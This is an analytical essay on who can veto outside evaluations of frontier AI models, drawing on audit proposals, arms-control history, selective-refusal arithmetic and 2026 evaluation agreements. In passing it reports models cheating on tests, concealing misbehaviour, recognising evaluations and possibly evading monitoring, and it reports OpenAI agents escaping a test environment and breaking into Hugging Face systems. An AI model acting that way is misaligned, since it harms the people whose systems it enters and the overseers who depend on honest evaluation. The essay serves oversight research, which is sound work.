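# Consent rules and single-party vetoes over outside verification of AI models

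## What is a consent rule, and whose agreement can an AI evaluation need?

Companies that build the most capable AI models let some outsiders test those models and check the safety practices around them. The purpose is verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a claim about an AI system is true or a promise about its development is being kept. A consent rule specifies whose agreement such an evaluation needs before it starts, while it runs or after it ends. In most evaluations today the developer has to agree, and often other parties do too.

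Suppose a team of biosecurity specialists wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The team has never published its test questions, because a model trained on the answers would score well by reproducing them. The developer runs the model on machines rented in another company's data centre. The team is a third-party evaluator, meaning a person or body independent of the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's practices. It may need agreement from up to five parties, including itself.

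The developer can withhold the most: the model, particular versions of it, documents, staff time, and the number of days the team gets.

The evaluator can also withhold its test questions. If they run on the developer's servers, the developer could copy them and train on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's explicit consent, and they report that companies often decline to guarantee this. Without that promise, an evaluator may prefer not to send its questions to the developer, unless a technical arrangement can replace the promise, such as a secure enclave (a protected area of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator).

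Some of the data may belong to someone else. A university laboratory might own part of the test set and refuse to let it leave the premises. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some training datasets and trade-secret protection limits how widely others can be shared. A developer willing to give access to its training data may therefore not be free to do so.

The cloud host owns the building and the processors. Its agreement hardly matters for a plain question-and-answer test, since the developer already pays to run the model there. It matters more if the evaluator wants to inspect the hardware or read the host's records of which machines ran which job. A government can also withhold permission for a person or for a category of information. For example, export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

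### Unanimity, thresholds and vetoes

If all five parties must agree before the test begins, the consent rule is a unanimity rule. It gives each party a single-party veto, which is the power to stop all or part of an evaluation by withholding agreement. A threshold rule requires agreement from a set number of parties, fewer than all, such as four of the five.

Even when every party is fairly willing, all five are much less likely to agree than at least four. If each party independently agreed nine times in ten, all five would agree in about 59% of cases (0.9 to the fifth power), and at least four would agree in about 92%. Real parties don't decide independently, so these figures are only an illustration.

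According to Brundage and colleagues, current AI evaluations almost always rest on confidential contracts that the developer and the evaluator negotiate. Both must agree to the contract, so a unanimity rule applies even if nobody calls it that.

Vetoes also differ in their source. A formal veto is granted by a contract, statute or treaty, as when a developer reserves the right to approve a report. A party has a practical veto when it controls something the evaluation needs, usually the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. If the developer holds the only copy, the other four parties can outvote it, but the test still won't happen until someone at the company loads the model. A threshold rule can therefore remove formal vetoes while leaving practical ones in place.

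Practical vetoes can be hard to recognise from outside. Brundage and colleagues list obstacles that include very low limits on how many queries an evaluator may send, model updates during a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers who switch to a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded. These are not necessarily refusals, and an evaluator will often be unable to tell whether they are.

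Open-weight models are a partial exception. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can download and run them, so the developer has no practical veto over tests of the model itself. It can still refuse access to its training data, staff and records.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant or refuse: access to the model, information about the model, and time.

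With black-box access, the shallowest kind, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. The biosecurity team would learn whether the model answers its questions correctly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this is the minimum access for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system and the same procedure still works after the developer changes the model's design. The paper also treats the results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which now looks too strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

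A bad score is also hard to interpret. The model may not know the answer, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the reply. To tell these apart, the team would want to test a version without the refusal training, switch off the filters, and read the model's written-out reasoning. The developer can refuse all three requests even if it lets the team question the model.

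Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, instead of drawing a great many samples. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning at this level. This is further training on the evaluator's own data, and it can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning.

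White-box access lets evaluators see a model's weights and the values it computes as it runs. Evaluators can alter those values and watch what changes, and such methods have uncovered dangerous capabilities that evaluators had missed when they only questioned the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a "de facto white-box" level of access, at which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly without copying its parameters. A developer can therefore agree to the tests without agreeing to hand over a copy of the model.

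Evaluators may also need contextual information about the model, such as its training data, code and documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access. Training data would show the biosecurity team how much hazardous biology the model was trained on and how much the developer's filters missed. Code and documentation show how the developer built and tested the system. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, re-running a developer's own test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules.

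With access to staff and records, an evaluator can also check whether the company did what its policy promised, by comparing release checklists and decision logs with what employees describe in interviews. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many of them depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. On that view, only an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer's organisation for a period, can see enough to assess those risks. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Questioning a model, for example, can't show whether the company's monitoring covered every deployment.

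Researchers define the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count the model's written-out reasoning and the version without refusal training as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues class the reasoning as grey-box access and the version without refusal training as outside-the-box access. A contract that promises only "grey-box access" therefore leaves room for dispute over which methods it covers, and it would be safer to list them individually.

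An evaluation can still fail if the evaluators have too little time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

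### More assurance, more permissions

How much access an evaluation needs depends on how certain its conclusions must be. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing," in which third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. They grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

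| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; questioning of several model versions; written statements from the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
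| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous presence; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

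The proposal calls for every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1 and for the few companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, only AAL-1 had any precedent. AAL-3 looked very difficult at best, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. The proposal's cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level, with "very high uncertainty".

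The audits in the table that could rule out deliberate deception are also the ones that the most parties could refuse. An AAL-1 audit needs little beyond the developer's agreement. AAL-4 includes inspections of physical facilities and destructive testing of hardware samples, both of which involve someone else's property when the developer rents its machines. It may also need security clearances, which only a government can grant.

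### Five points at which a party can refuse

An evaluation needs further consent after the agreement to begin. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developer's judgement.

The next thing to agree on is scope, meaning which versions, risks and documents the evaluation covers. The Forum's principle is that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. This is ordinary security practice, but if the developer decides what is necessary, the evaluator may end up examining the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that correctly finds a company's flagship product under good control but does not cover a riskier internal model.

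A party can also accept an evaluation but object to a proposed reviewer. Sometimes the objection is sound, for example when the reviewer owns shares in a competitor. But in a field with few specialists, rejecting one or two people could stop a biosecurity test altogether.

The fourth point is continuation. The developer can cut off access partway through the evaluation, or replace the model with a new version and not invite the evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues say the second happens often, and it leaves a published finding about a system that no longer exists. They propose that the agreement specify in advance when a party may restrict or revoke access, and provide for quick, independent mediation of disputes.

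The last step that can require consent is publication. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and at its current tier of access it needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic does not make everything public because, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

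Agreeing to start an evaluation doesn't settle whether a party will agree to the later steps, partly because nobody knows at the start what the test will find. A company can agree to an evaluation in good faith and object to the report only when it reads the draft. The parties with a say also change along the way. The cloud host has little interest in what the report contains. The laboratory that owns the test questions may not care who runs them but care a great deal whether they appear in an appendix.

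### Consent once, or every time

Parties can consent once, in advance, to many evaluations, or an evaluator can ask for consent each time. Asking each time lets a developer weigh the particular test, team and model. It also gives every party with a veto a new chance to use it on each new model, and the negotiation takes days that the evaluator could have spent testing. Common standards for evaluation terms would save some of that time, as Charnock and colleagues point out, even where the developer keeps the right to refuse.

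The higher assurance levels can't work without advance consent. At AAL-3, the auditor has authority to examine any area of concern, so the developer in effect agrees in advance to requests that nobody has thought of yet. AAL-4 includes unannounced inspections, and asking permission before each one would alert the developer.

A developer that consents in advance gives up its formal veto over later evaluations, but it can still block them in practice by stalling, and the evaluator then has only whatever remedy the contract provides. Advance consent also binds only the parties that gave it. If the developer in the biosecurity example signed a standing agreement, the team would still need consent from the owner of the questions and, for some tests, from the host and the government.

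## How does a right to refuse weaken monitoring, and why do parties want one?

Parties to an AI evaluation often have good reasons to want a right to refuse it. Training one of the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model for nothing and could also remove its safeguards. The biosecurity team in the earlier example wants a version of the model without refusal training, and a careful developer would be especially reluctant to let that version leave its servers.

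Even shallow access reveals some information about a model, and deeper access reveals more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that researchers have used ordinary query access to work out features of a model's design and to recover parts of its training data.

The evaluator also has secrets, including its test questions and its scoring method. A developer that knows how answers will be scored can tune the model to the score, even without seeing the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emission controls only then. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows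 when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Test questions about pathogens or cyberattacks can also be dangerous if they leak.

Some motives are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues mention that developers might keep training data secret to protect themselves from copyright claims, or give evaluators a different version of the model than the public uses. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer refused for these reasons or for security.

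### When both sides have secrets

Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where one party needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when each party needs such information from the other. The evaluator needs details of the model, while the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling sensitive material safely. The developer can get that assurance most easily by watching what the evaluator does, but this can reveal the test questions.

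In practice, the developer usually wins this contest. Evaluators often send their questions through an interface that the developer runs, and they have to trust that it isn't logging them. So the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set, which is the better test, to protect it.

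There are two objections to giving evaluators so much privacy. The public may want to check whether a test was any good, and a developer that knows the method may be able to improve it. Anthropic said after one early audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators to meet the first objection. They reply to the second that developers could give evaluators more access and information without seeing the tests, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. That extra work seems justified where the developer might be tempted to train for the test, but less clearly so where the test is routine. Secure hardware and cryptography may eventually reduce the conflict, though they also require somebody's cooperation.

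### When reassurance exposes too much

States face a harsher version of this problem, because the party that receives the information may be an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a state that could secretly build weapons and another that wants to stop it. The first state will resist the temptation to cheat in secret only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

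Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the state would gain from new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other state can withdraw as punishment, and δ discounts later gains and losses. The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive.

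If inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could raise τ until the condition held. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors who look for banned weapons also see where the permitted ones are and how well guarded the base is. Past some point, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the deal. So monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. If deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but inspections that give more than a 40% chance would make an attack worthwhile, no level of monitoring can sustain the deal.

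How inspections work partly determines how severe the conflict is. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later decided it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much. The 1987 treaty still provided for intrusive inspections but protected key military secrets. American negotiators had designed a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

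*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. To check a declaration, a monitor might want to see chip inventories, network traffic and the work the chips were doing. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Better analysis software would help the monitor detect cheating, but also extract these secrets.

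Coe and Vaynman's model fits company evaluations less well. An evaluator isn't normally preparing to attack the developer, and a contract can make it liable for a leak. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third-party monitor, provided both sides trust it to reveal only whether the inspected party is complying. A developer that doubts the evaluator's security, or suspects that its staff will later join a competitor, still faces much the same problem as in the original model.

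### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

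Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from seismology, as Daley notes. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its diplomatic records, mentions disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections it needed. That spring the American and British ambassadors proposed another formula, a fixed total of inspections spread over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, put the total at about 30, or slightly more than four a year.

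The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then withdrew even the small offer. On 15 July he told the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham that he would not accept a single inspection. Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman's record, reports Khrushchev's reply that this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev said it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

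On 5 August, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. It required no inspections. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Western side had told Khrushchev that it preferred a full ban but would accept this one as a first step.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty is probably the best argument for letting parties refuse. The Soviet Union would not have signed a treaty that required inspections, and the treaty without them still ended atmospheric testing by three nuclear powers. But it did not ban underground tests, the one kind that outsiders needed Soviet cooperation to monitor. Inspections also weren't the only issue. Harriman, the chief US negotiator, came to think that Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, so a different inspection formula might not have changed much.

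### How often five parties agree

The five parties in the earlier example, each agreeing 90% of the time, would all agree in only 59% of cases if they decided independently. If they must all agree a second time before the evaluator can publish, and those decisions are independent too, the evaluator could publish in only 35% of cases.

Refusals are unlikely to be independent, though. If all five parties object to the same tenth of the tests, 90% go ahead and the extra vetoes block nothing more. At the other extreme, each party objects to a different tenth, and only half go ahead. Something like this can happen when one party will agree only on a condition that makes another refuse. For example, a developer may agree only if it can watch the queries, and an evaluator only if it can't.

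Between these extremes, correlation can raise the share of tests that every party accepts while lowering it for sensitive tests. Suppose half the tests are routine and half are sensitive, and each party agrees to 98% of the routine tests and 82% of the sensitive ones. Each party's average is still 90%. All five now agree to 64% of the tests overall, up from 59%, but to 90% of the routine tests and only 37% of the sensitive ones. The tests most likely to uncover a serious danger may well be among the sensitive ones.

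### When violators refuse more often

So far, the parties have refused because a test is sensitive, but they may also refuse because of what it would reveal. Selective refusal means that parties with something to hide refuse more often than others.

Suppose a monitoring body asks each of 2,000 developers to allow one test, and 5% of them are breaking a rule. Of the violators, 70% refuse, compared with 5% of the compliant developers. The test catches 80% of the violators who allow it and never flags a compliant developer. These rates are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other rates.

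| | Number | Refuse | Agree | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 100 | 70 | 30 | 24 |
| Compliant developers | 1,900 | 95 | 1,805 | 0 |
| All developers | 2,000 | 165 | 1,835 | 24 |

Developers grant about 92% of the requests, but the monitoring body catches only 24% of the violators. If the same number of refusals were spread evenly across violators and compliant developers, it would catch about 73%.

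A better test wouldn't help much, because even a perfect one would catch only the 30 violators who agreed to take it. Halving the violators' refusal rate, from 70% to 35%, would let the original test catch 52. The monitoring body would also find violations in only 1.3% of its tests, so anyone who took that figure as the overall violation rate would underestimate the true rate of 5%.

Abolishing the veto might not catch more violators, because if joining the scheme is voluntary, those that want to avoid tests can decline to join. A scheme without a veto would catch more than the one in the table only if more than 30 of the 100 violators still joined, which depends on what they would lose by staying out.

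### Does a refusal give the violator away?

A defender of the veto can reply that refusing doesn't protect the 70 violators who did so, because everyone can see that they refused. This argument comes from economics. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. They found that buyers can learn the quality of every product even if the law doesn't require sellers to reveal anything, a result often called unravelling.

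Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 6, so the developers with 10 and 8 do better by proving theirs. The average of the remaining three is then 4, so the developer with 6 proves its score too. The average of the last two is 3, so the developer with 4 does the same. Only the developer with 2 stays silent, and everyone can tell its score is the lowest.

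The result assumes that developers lose nothing by proving their scores. If each developer would lose secrets worth six points by allowing a test, the best one would end up with 4, less than the 6 it gets by staying silent. All five would then stay silent, and the public would learn nothing from their silence. If the loss were smaller, some of the best developers would allow the test and the others would not. The result also assumes that each developer knows its own score and that the public knows this. A developer may not know what its model can do until someone runs the test.

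In the table, a refusal is fairly strong evidence of a violation. Of the 165 developers that refuse, 70 are violators, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 42%. If compliant developers, to protect their secrets, refused 40% of requests and violators behaved as before, there would be 830 refusals, still with only 70 from violators. A refusal would then raise the probability only to 8%. An investigator who followed up every refusal would have to work through five times as many cases to find the same 70 violators.

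The case for a veto therefore undermines the claim that refusals expose violators. If innocent developers have better reasons to refuse, more of them will, and a violator's refusal becomes weaker evidence of guilt.

A party may even refuse inspections to hide its weakness. Coe and Vaynman found that Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because it feared inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. The head of the navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and officials feared the French would stop believing the promise.

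### How officials read Iraq's obstruction

Iraq provides a historical test of treating refusal as evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and accept inspections. The Arms Control Association explains that the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to declare everything for inspectors to verify before the Council decided whether to lift sanctions.

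Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and at first it was hiding weapons work. It concealed most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. An official who inferred such concealment from a blocked inspection in the early 1990s would often have been right.

That inference later failed, because Iraq kept blocking inspections after it had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, that Saddam was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors who wanted to be sure about weapons had to visit the palaces where he lived and question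 his guards. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites like these, and in recordings of his meetings senior officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Many people outside Iraq saw only the obstruction. Before the war, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* described seven years of "tricks and obfuscations", all meant to protect weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, the American intelligence community relied almost entirely on presumption when it concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. Because Iraq was known to be good at concealment, the intelligence community gave little weight to the lack of direct evidence. Some analysts suggested that the obstruction might also reflect concern for the regime's security, but senior officials took it as a sign of hidden weapons.

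In January 2006, the CIA reviewed its mistake about Iraq's weapons and faulted analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship". The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, later obtained the review. According to TIME magazine's summary, the agency had believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

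The later obstruction should have counted for little as evidence that Iraq was armed. Suppose an armed Iraq would have blocked inspectors from the palaces 90% of the time, and a disarmed Iraq 80% of the time, because both had a dictator to protect. An analyst who thought the two equally likely should have raised the probability that Iraq was armed from 50% to 53% after a refusal. The real figures are unknown, but any analyst who raised it much further was assuming that a disarmed Iraq would have let the inspectors in.

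Coe and Vaynman go further and say that if inspections hadn't threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. It is plausible that Iraq would have accepted them, but it is harder to believe that the war would have been avoided, because the Wisconsin Project reported at the time that some supporters of war expected inspections to fail and hoped the failure would trigger the war.

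Saddam's Iraq differs from an AI company in ways that include Iraq's long record of deception and the attempts to overthrow its government. But a company can also keep innocent secrets in the same place as evidence of a violation. A server that holds records of an undeclared training run may also hold the company's most valuable research. If the company refuses to open the server, an outsider will need other information to work out why.

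### When a party refuses only part of an evaluation

A developer can also agree to an evaluation but withhold some of what the evaluator needs. How much this weakens the evaluation depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues measured this in a November 2026 paper by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the access to the model's internals, the number of queries or recorded replies, and the size of the probe, which represented computing power.

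The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two classes, and used the probe to estimate the gap for each one. Access to internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. This makes sense because the gap depends on the outputs, which the auditor can already see. A developer that refused to reveal the model's internals would do little harm to this audit if it allowed plenty of queries.

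The second task was to catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sent a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose these false responses to look plausible. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw number behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

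In the third task, the probe had to recognise lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data couldn't fully make up for a refusal to show that first layer. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 recorded replies and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and one layer.

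Scores varied between models, which the averages don't show. Given only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so an access rule that suits one model may be too weak for another. Probes with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and more access made them worse at detecting some kinds.

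A developer can therefore refuse quite a lot without ruining an audit, depending on what it refuses. A lie detector might need access to only one internal layer, which is much easier to grant than a copy of the weights. But the results for the second task are more worrying, because developers with something to hide are the most likely to substitute answers. Such a developer could appear very cooperative by offering unlimited queries while refusing any view of the internals.

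These are early results. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used lies from a benchmark in which the system prompt told the models to deceive. The researchers knew the right answers when they trained their probes, which a real auditor usually wouldn't. Their plots show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which inflates the scores, although a different method might do better with the same access. The researchers also didn't test several kinds of access that developers refuse in practice, such as internal records or a version of the model without safeguards.

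### Delay and the threat of refusal

A party that doesn't want to refuse outright can delay instead. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a favourite Iraqi tactic, holding inspectors up for an hour or two while officials "cleansed" a site. The worst Iraq could expect in return was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes. Delay is harder to punish than refusal because it often has an innocent explanation. For example, a company may need time for a legal review or to find the engineer who knows how to load the model.

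Delaying an AI evaluation can weaken it almost as much as refusing it. If a developer has fixed its launch date and spends two weeks negotiating the contract, an evaluator who expected 20 business days has only ten. If the rule concerns training, the evaluator may arrive after the developer has finished the model and copied it. Daley observes that a system that detects a forbidden training run at that stage provides "information, not a warning".

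The threat of refusal can also change what the evaluator asks for. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators have very little bargaining power in voluntary evaluations because the developer can walk away without consequences. They add that a badly written law could give evaluators too much power and put the security of models at risk.

The one outside investigation of a serious OpenAI incident in 2026 was narrowly limited. The company's AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Refusing to cooperate would have drawn more criticism than these limits did, but the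 investigators had little leverage if they wanted any access.

Repeated bargaining can wear down even a compulsory scheme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in its prewar report *Disarming Iraq* that Iraq had used renegotiations to restrict inspectors more and more tightly. In the test-ban talks, the West reduced the number of inspections it sought from 20 to seven, then to an average of about four, and ended up with none. Better seismology may explain some of that retreat, but Khrushchev could also wait for the next offer.

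An evaluator who has learned what a developer will refuse may stop asking for it, so no refusal is recorded. In the earlier example, if the monitoring body dropped every request it expected developers to refuse, developers would grant nearly 100% of the remaining requests, but the body would still catch at most 24 of the 100 violators.

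## What can AI developers refuse in voluntary evaluations?

Unless a law requires a developer to admit evaluators, it can refuse anything it hasn't agreed to in a contract. These contracts changed considerably in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies.

### The older contracts

Evaluators of unreleased models used to work mostly from outside, under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. Evaluators could use their results for research but needed written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included unreleased models, their outputs, and the evaluator's own findings from using them. It also included the terms of the agreement, so on a literal reading evaluators could not disclose the approval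 requirement without permission.

The veto over findings weakened once OpenAI released a model, because one excerpt defines unreleased models as those not yet public on the planned publication date. But that definition also covers individual versions of a model. Evaluators often want to test a version without refusal training. The public never gets that version, so results from it could stay confidential long after the launch.

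OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the test. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check for confidential material and leave judgements about risk alone, and it changed none of its conclusions (METR, 2026). But it warned readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

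The warning was useful, but OpenAI had approved the post it appeared in. Readers who doubted that the company had left the conclusions alone had only METR's assurance, which was subject to the same veto.

The access was also too shallow to show whether a model was hiding its faults, the question that worried METR most. METR could query the finished model and read its raw written-out reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company. The model cheated on tests and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices these faults would probably notice worse ones. But if a later model showed fewer faults, it might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

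### The investigation at OpenAI

The investigation that followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 gave outsiders some of that access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried it out under the limits described earlier, including a list of seven agreed questions. They also had trouble getting the records. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that a planned two days at OpenAI became six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

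OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since a company that collects transcripts after a serious incident may not know what is missing. But if the investigators had accepted the original two days, they would have based their report on a less complete record and might not have noticed.

Even six days was short for the amount of material. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but that gives little reason to doubt Greenblatt's complaint, which is about his own team's work.

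OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

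This admission is more troubling than the redactions because the researchers softened their report without OpenAI having to ask. Any company that might one day have an incident could read the report and decide whether to let investigators like them in. That power to refuse affected how the researchers wrote the report, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

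Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report, is more positive about the result. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says the team tried to publish as much of its evidence as it could, although it left out its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader can now interpret the evidence about as well as she can. She may be right about the published evidence, but even a careful reader can't recover what OpenAI removed.

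### Promises in September, bargaining in October

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI referred to "editorial independence". Late that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that names independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but does not specify how the evaluations should work.

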